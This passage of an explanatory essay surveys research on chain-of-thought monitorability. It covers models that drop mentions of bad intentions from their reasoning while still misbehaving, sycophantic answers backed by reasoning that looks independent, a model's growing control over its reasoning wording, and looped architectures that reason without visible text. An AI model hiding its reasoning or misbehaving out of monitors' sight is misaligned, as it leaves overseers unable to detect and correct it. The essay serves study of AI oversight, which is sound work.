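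The SEC then reconsidered the matter, reached the same result, and this time cited its experience. The Supreme Court upheld that decision in 1947. The rule encourages officials to work out their justification before they act, and it keeps their lawyers from inventing one in court. But it can't ensure that the justification is the real reason. Ross's staff, for example, found their rationale for the census question well before he announced it.

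### Optimizing the words

Training can optimize a language model's stated reasons directly, while scrutiny can only encourage a person to give better ones, so the comparison between training and human accountability fails on this point. An audit firm can promote auditors who write balanced files, but it can't directly adjust their brains to make them write that way. Developers can score many of a model's chains of thought, then change its weights so that text like the high-scoring examples becomes more likely. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker et al., 2025) found that penalizing bad intentions in reasoning text can remove mentions of those intentions without stopping the misbehavior.

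Partly for this reason, the *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, advises developers not to train chains of thought to "look nice", other things being equal. It also declines to recommend publishing them, because a public audience would create pressure to tidy them up. The auditors' files suggest this worry is reasonable, but keeping chains of thought private also prevents outsiders from checking them.

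OpenAI has disclosed that it accidentally graded chains of thought while training several released models, including GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear loss of monitorability in its analyses but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expects that enough pressure of this kind would damage monitorability.

### Rewarding reasons that predict behavior

Training can also reward a chain of thought for being informative rather than for looking good. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) reward reasoning that lets a reader predict what the model would do in a different case.

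Suppose a question includes the remark that a Stanford professor favors A, and the model answers A. A second model, the simulator, reads the question, the reasoning and the answer, and predicts what the first model would answer without the remark. The researchers then ask the first model the question without the remark. If the simulator's prediction was wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to state the professor's influence, with up to ten attempts to make the simulator predict correctly. Training makes the successful version more likely and the original less likely. It also discourages claims that the professor mattered when the answer would have been the same anyway. The model can still follow the professor, as long as its reasoning says so.

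Hase and Potts measure the gain with G-mean, the square root of the score that Guan and colleagues use for monitors. For GPT-OSS-120B, G-mean rose by 31 to 48 points out of 100 on four sets of questions with planted cues. On one set, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, the monitor's detection rate rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. Scores also improved on cues absent from training.

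The researchers also tried asking for better reasons. One prompt told Qwen3-235B exactly how they would test its reasoning, much like telling a person that they will have to justify themselves. The prompt helped, but training beat the best prompt by 25 points.

Hase and Potts's results count against Zaman and Srivastava's suggestion that models leave hints out of single chains of thought for lack of space. After training on rewritten reasoning, GPT-OSS-120B disclosed far more, even though its chains of thought averaged 133 words, down from 137. Reinforcement learning with the same reward but no rewriting lengthened them to an average of 187 words, took about five times as long to reach a similar score, and did worse on unfamiliar cues.

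In one example, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last donut, and the user adds that the answer is probably no. Before training, the model answered no and called the offense minor. Afterward, it argued that eating the donut was wrong, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and answered no. A reader could now predict that the model would have answered yes without the user's opinion. But training may have changed how the model decides as well as what it reports. Before training, it may have moved toward the user's view without working out its own, whereas now it may work out its own view and then defer. The new explanation could therefore describe the current process accurately without revealing much about the earlier one.

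The method works much less well on other changes to a question. When Hase and Potts tested ordinary variations, such as asking for the least of something instead of the most, the simulator's accuracy rose by only about two points. On two of the four sets of questions, that gain came from the model's answers becoming more consistent rather than from its reasoning becoming more informative. The method also worked less well on cues against an answer, such as a note marking an option as incorrect. For Qwen3-235B, the G-mean rose from 53% to 57% on these cues, compared with 34% to 72% on cues in favor of an answer. Training on planted cues did not carry over to the ordinary variations, so a developer would probably need training examples of every kind of influence that matters.

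### Training for consistency

Most training scores a model's answers one at a time, and an answer that bends to the user's opinion can look perfectly sensible by itself. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose scoring related answers together. One version of their objective is to find the weights θ that maximize

L(θ) + λ · E[φ(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂)]

Here L is the usual score for individual answers, and E is an average over pairs of questions, *x*, and answers, *y*. The function φ is 0 if the two answers are consistent and −1 if they aren't, and λ sets how much consistency counts. If the two questions differ only in the opinion the user expresses, the model loses points whenever its answer changes. This version is meant to remove the user's influence, whereas Hase and Potts leave it in place and train the model to disclose it.

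Developers can use the same approach to compare a model's description of itself with what it does. If a model predicts that it would refuse one request but not another, and then refuses both, a developer can use training to change either the description or the behavior. Changing the behavior would give the model something like the commitment that Peters attributes to people, who try to live up to the reasons they give.

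This is a position paper that rests largely on earlier work, such as Plunkett's, which trained models to report their preferences. It gives no faithfulness figure to compare with Hase and Potts's. Pres and colleagues also cite an experiment in which consistency training made models more sycophantic. A model that always agrees with its users is consistent in one sense, so the effect of the training depends heavily on which questions the developer pairs and what counts as a match.

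### Gains that nobody trained for

Chen and colleagues found that rewarding models only for correct answers made them disclose hints a little more often at first. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, tested how far this depends on the training data. They trained two small reasoning models, with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, on software-checkable tasks in mathematics, code, science and instruction following (such as keeping to a word limit). Another model then read the chains of thought and tried to detect, among other things, the influence of hints.

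The table gives the two models' average gain on Guan and colleagues' score, which runs from 0 to 1.

| Training data | Gain by step 300 | Further gain by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

These figures somewhat overstate the early gain because they use the highest score within the first 300 steps, and the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. Science training also made the larger model slightly harder to monitor on science questions and much harder to monitor on code. Getting better at the tasks did not reliably make either model easier to monitor.

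Adding instruction following at the end worked best. The larger model reached 0.639 that way, compared with 0.542 without any instruction-following data. But that version trained for 1,200 steps and the others for 800, so some of the difference may come from the extra training. The gains are also much smaller than those from training for disclosure. Hase and Potts's rise from 34% to 72%, squared to put it on the same scale, is roughly 0.12 to 0.52, although the models and hints were different.

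Xiong and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to the models giving less varied responses and attending more to the prompt. They did not find that answers came to depend more on the reasoning. A model that attends more to the prompt may mention the professor more often, which helps a monitor, even if its written steps don't influence the answer any more than before.

### Control over the reasoning text

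A model that can word its reasoning as instructed could, in principle, keep things out of it. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that none of 13 models followed instructions about the wording of their reasoning more than 15.4% of the time.

About six months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) undercut that reassurance. It reports results from the same set of tests, with instructions such as alternating capital and lowercase letters throughout the reasoning. Longer reasoning is harder to control, so the fairest comparison is between chains of similar length. Among those of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol managed 16.1%, and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking only 1.7%. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also found an increase in its own tests, from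 48% for Sol to 93% for Astra.

Astra's control over the wording of its reasoning increased during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models, and OpenAI doesn't yet know why. The company is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning text, and quite confident that changes to the model's architecture are not responsible. A model that can control its wording may not use that ability to hide anything. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports no evidence that Astra conceals reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text.

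In tests that did not encourage Astra to evade monitors, its monitorability declined mostly because it writes less, and sometimes almost nothing, before it answers. The gap in monitorability between Astra and Sol narrows when both write at length, but it doesn't always close. In a set of health questions, the patient's stated opinion shifted Astra's answers, while its reasoning gave what looked like an independent case for them. Astra's final answers acknowledged the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did. Young had found the opposite pattern in open-weight models, whose replies left out hints that their reasoning mentioned. An overseer of Astra would therefore benefit from reading both its reasoning and its final answers.

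### Reasoning that leaves the text

A model that can solve a problem without writing anything gives a monitor no reasoning to read. The UK institute measured this ability on competition mathematics by estimating the problem length, in minutes, at which a model that wrote no reasoning solved half the problems. That length was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol. The institute cautions that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate its figure.

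Part of the increase might come from the model's design. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, describes reports that part of Astra uses "recurrent depth", also known as a looped transformer. An ordinary transformer passes each token through its layers once, while a looped one sends the token's internal numbers through some of the layers again before writing anything. This saves computing power by reusing the same weights.

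In the puzzle with 200 pointers, a model with 60 layers had to write down at least three intermediate names. If it runs 30 of those layers four times instead of once, it can take 30 + (4 × 30) = 150 steps per round, so it needs only two rounds and has to write down one intermediate name. If it runs all 60 layers four times, it can take 240 steps and doesn't have to write down any. The argument that hard problems force a model to write out its reasoning still holds, but it applies to fewer problems.

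Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote on X that if the report was true, the company seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. Other critics worried less about Astra itself than about competitors copying the technique and taking it further. Constantin points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-authored the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues that asked developers to report such changes.

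Pachocki replied that OpenAI cares deeply about monitoring chains of thought and would share more about Astra's architecture later. He and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited the use of looping to keep the reasoning legible. He also expected monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture.

OpenAI's later research gives some support to both sides. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026) reports that some architectural changes improve a model's ability to reason without text. Making the underlying model better at predicting text, which every developer tries to do, also improves this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its written reasoning. The team calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes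 that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent. Keeping the ordinary architecture would therefore slow this decline but not prevent it.

Some experimental models replace the written steps with latent reasoning, lists of numbers that the model feeds back into itself. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, tested whether this makes a hint's influence harder to detect. They used versions of a one-billion-parameter model that reasoned in text, reasoned in numbers, or answered directly. They gave the correct answer as the hint and trained the models to exploit it, so that every version relied on hints often enough to study.

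The most consistent way to detect a hint's influence was a probe that read the model's activations as it gave its answer. The probe worked across all the versions, so the activations still carried signs of the hint's influence even when no reasoning was visible. Reading the text worked about as well for arithmetic. If the written sums come to 50 and the model answers 60, something other than the sums produced the answer. Reading the text worked less well for common-sense questions, because a model can write a reasonable argument for any answer it is given. Translating the latent steps back into words helped with arithmetic but not with common-sense questions.

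Ferreira and colleagues conclude that, in their tests, the task and the access to the model's internals mattered more than whether the reasoning was in text. This is mildly encouraging, but the models were tiny and wrote only a few short reasoning steps, so there was little text to lose. The probe also needed training examples, which the researchers labeled by running each question with and without the hint. An overseer who doesn't know what influence to look for can't prepare such examples, but might still notice something odd in a written chain of thought.

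### What developers could disclose

Outsiders can't usually see a leading model's raw reasoning, so they depend on its developer to say how readable and informative that reasoning is. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) proposes that developers regularly report on five things.

| Indicator | What the developer would disclose |
|---|---|
| Access and architecture | Raw chains of thought and relevant design details, for approved outsiders |
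| Naturalness | Average readability, from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow) |
| Faithfulness | Results of several kinds of test, before and after the later stages of training |
| Detection | The share of harmful actions that monitors miss |
| Uplift | How much better monitors do with the chain of thought than with actions alone |

They ask for several faithfulness tests, such as hint tests, altered steps and paraphrasing, because each one misses something.

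Davies and Bearman checked what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026. They rated all three as fully disclosing uplift and only partly disclosing everything else. The companies use different tests and definitions, so a reader can't tell whose models are easiest to monitor. All three have acknowledged that monitoring is getting harder. Google DeepMind, for example, described Gemini 4 Argon as "more challenging" to monitor than its past models, though still legible.

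Other researchers would focus on architecture. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues want developers to report "opaque serial depth", the longest computation a model can perform without producing an intermediate step that people can interpret. In the pointer puzzle, looping half the layers would raise this depth from 60 steps to 150. The figure would reveal a change before any monitor failed. But companies guard such details closely, and Greenblatt's group wants outsiders to verify them. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan would require developers to show that any move away from written reasoning had not made the model harder to monitor.

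Reporting a score also gives developers an incentive to improve it. If they compete on readability, they may train their models to write pleasant reasoning, which the Frontier Model Forum advises against. Davies and Bearman try to limit this by asking for several indicators and leaving the choice of tests open. That flexibility makes the results harder to game but also harder to compare between companies. They also recommend an audit by people with deeper access, such as evaluators working inside the companies.

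Disclosure may not change what companies do. OpenAI reported Astra's decline in monitorability on the day it released the model, and justified the release on the grounds that Astra was better aligned than its predecessor. The company says it will not accept further decline beyond a certain limit unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behavior extends beyond its training. If OpenAI published that limit and the test for it, outsiders could check whether the company keeps to it.
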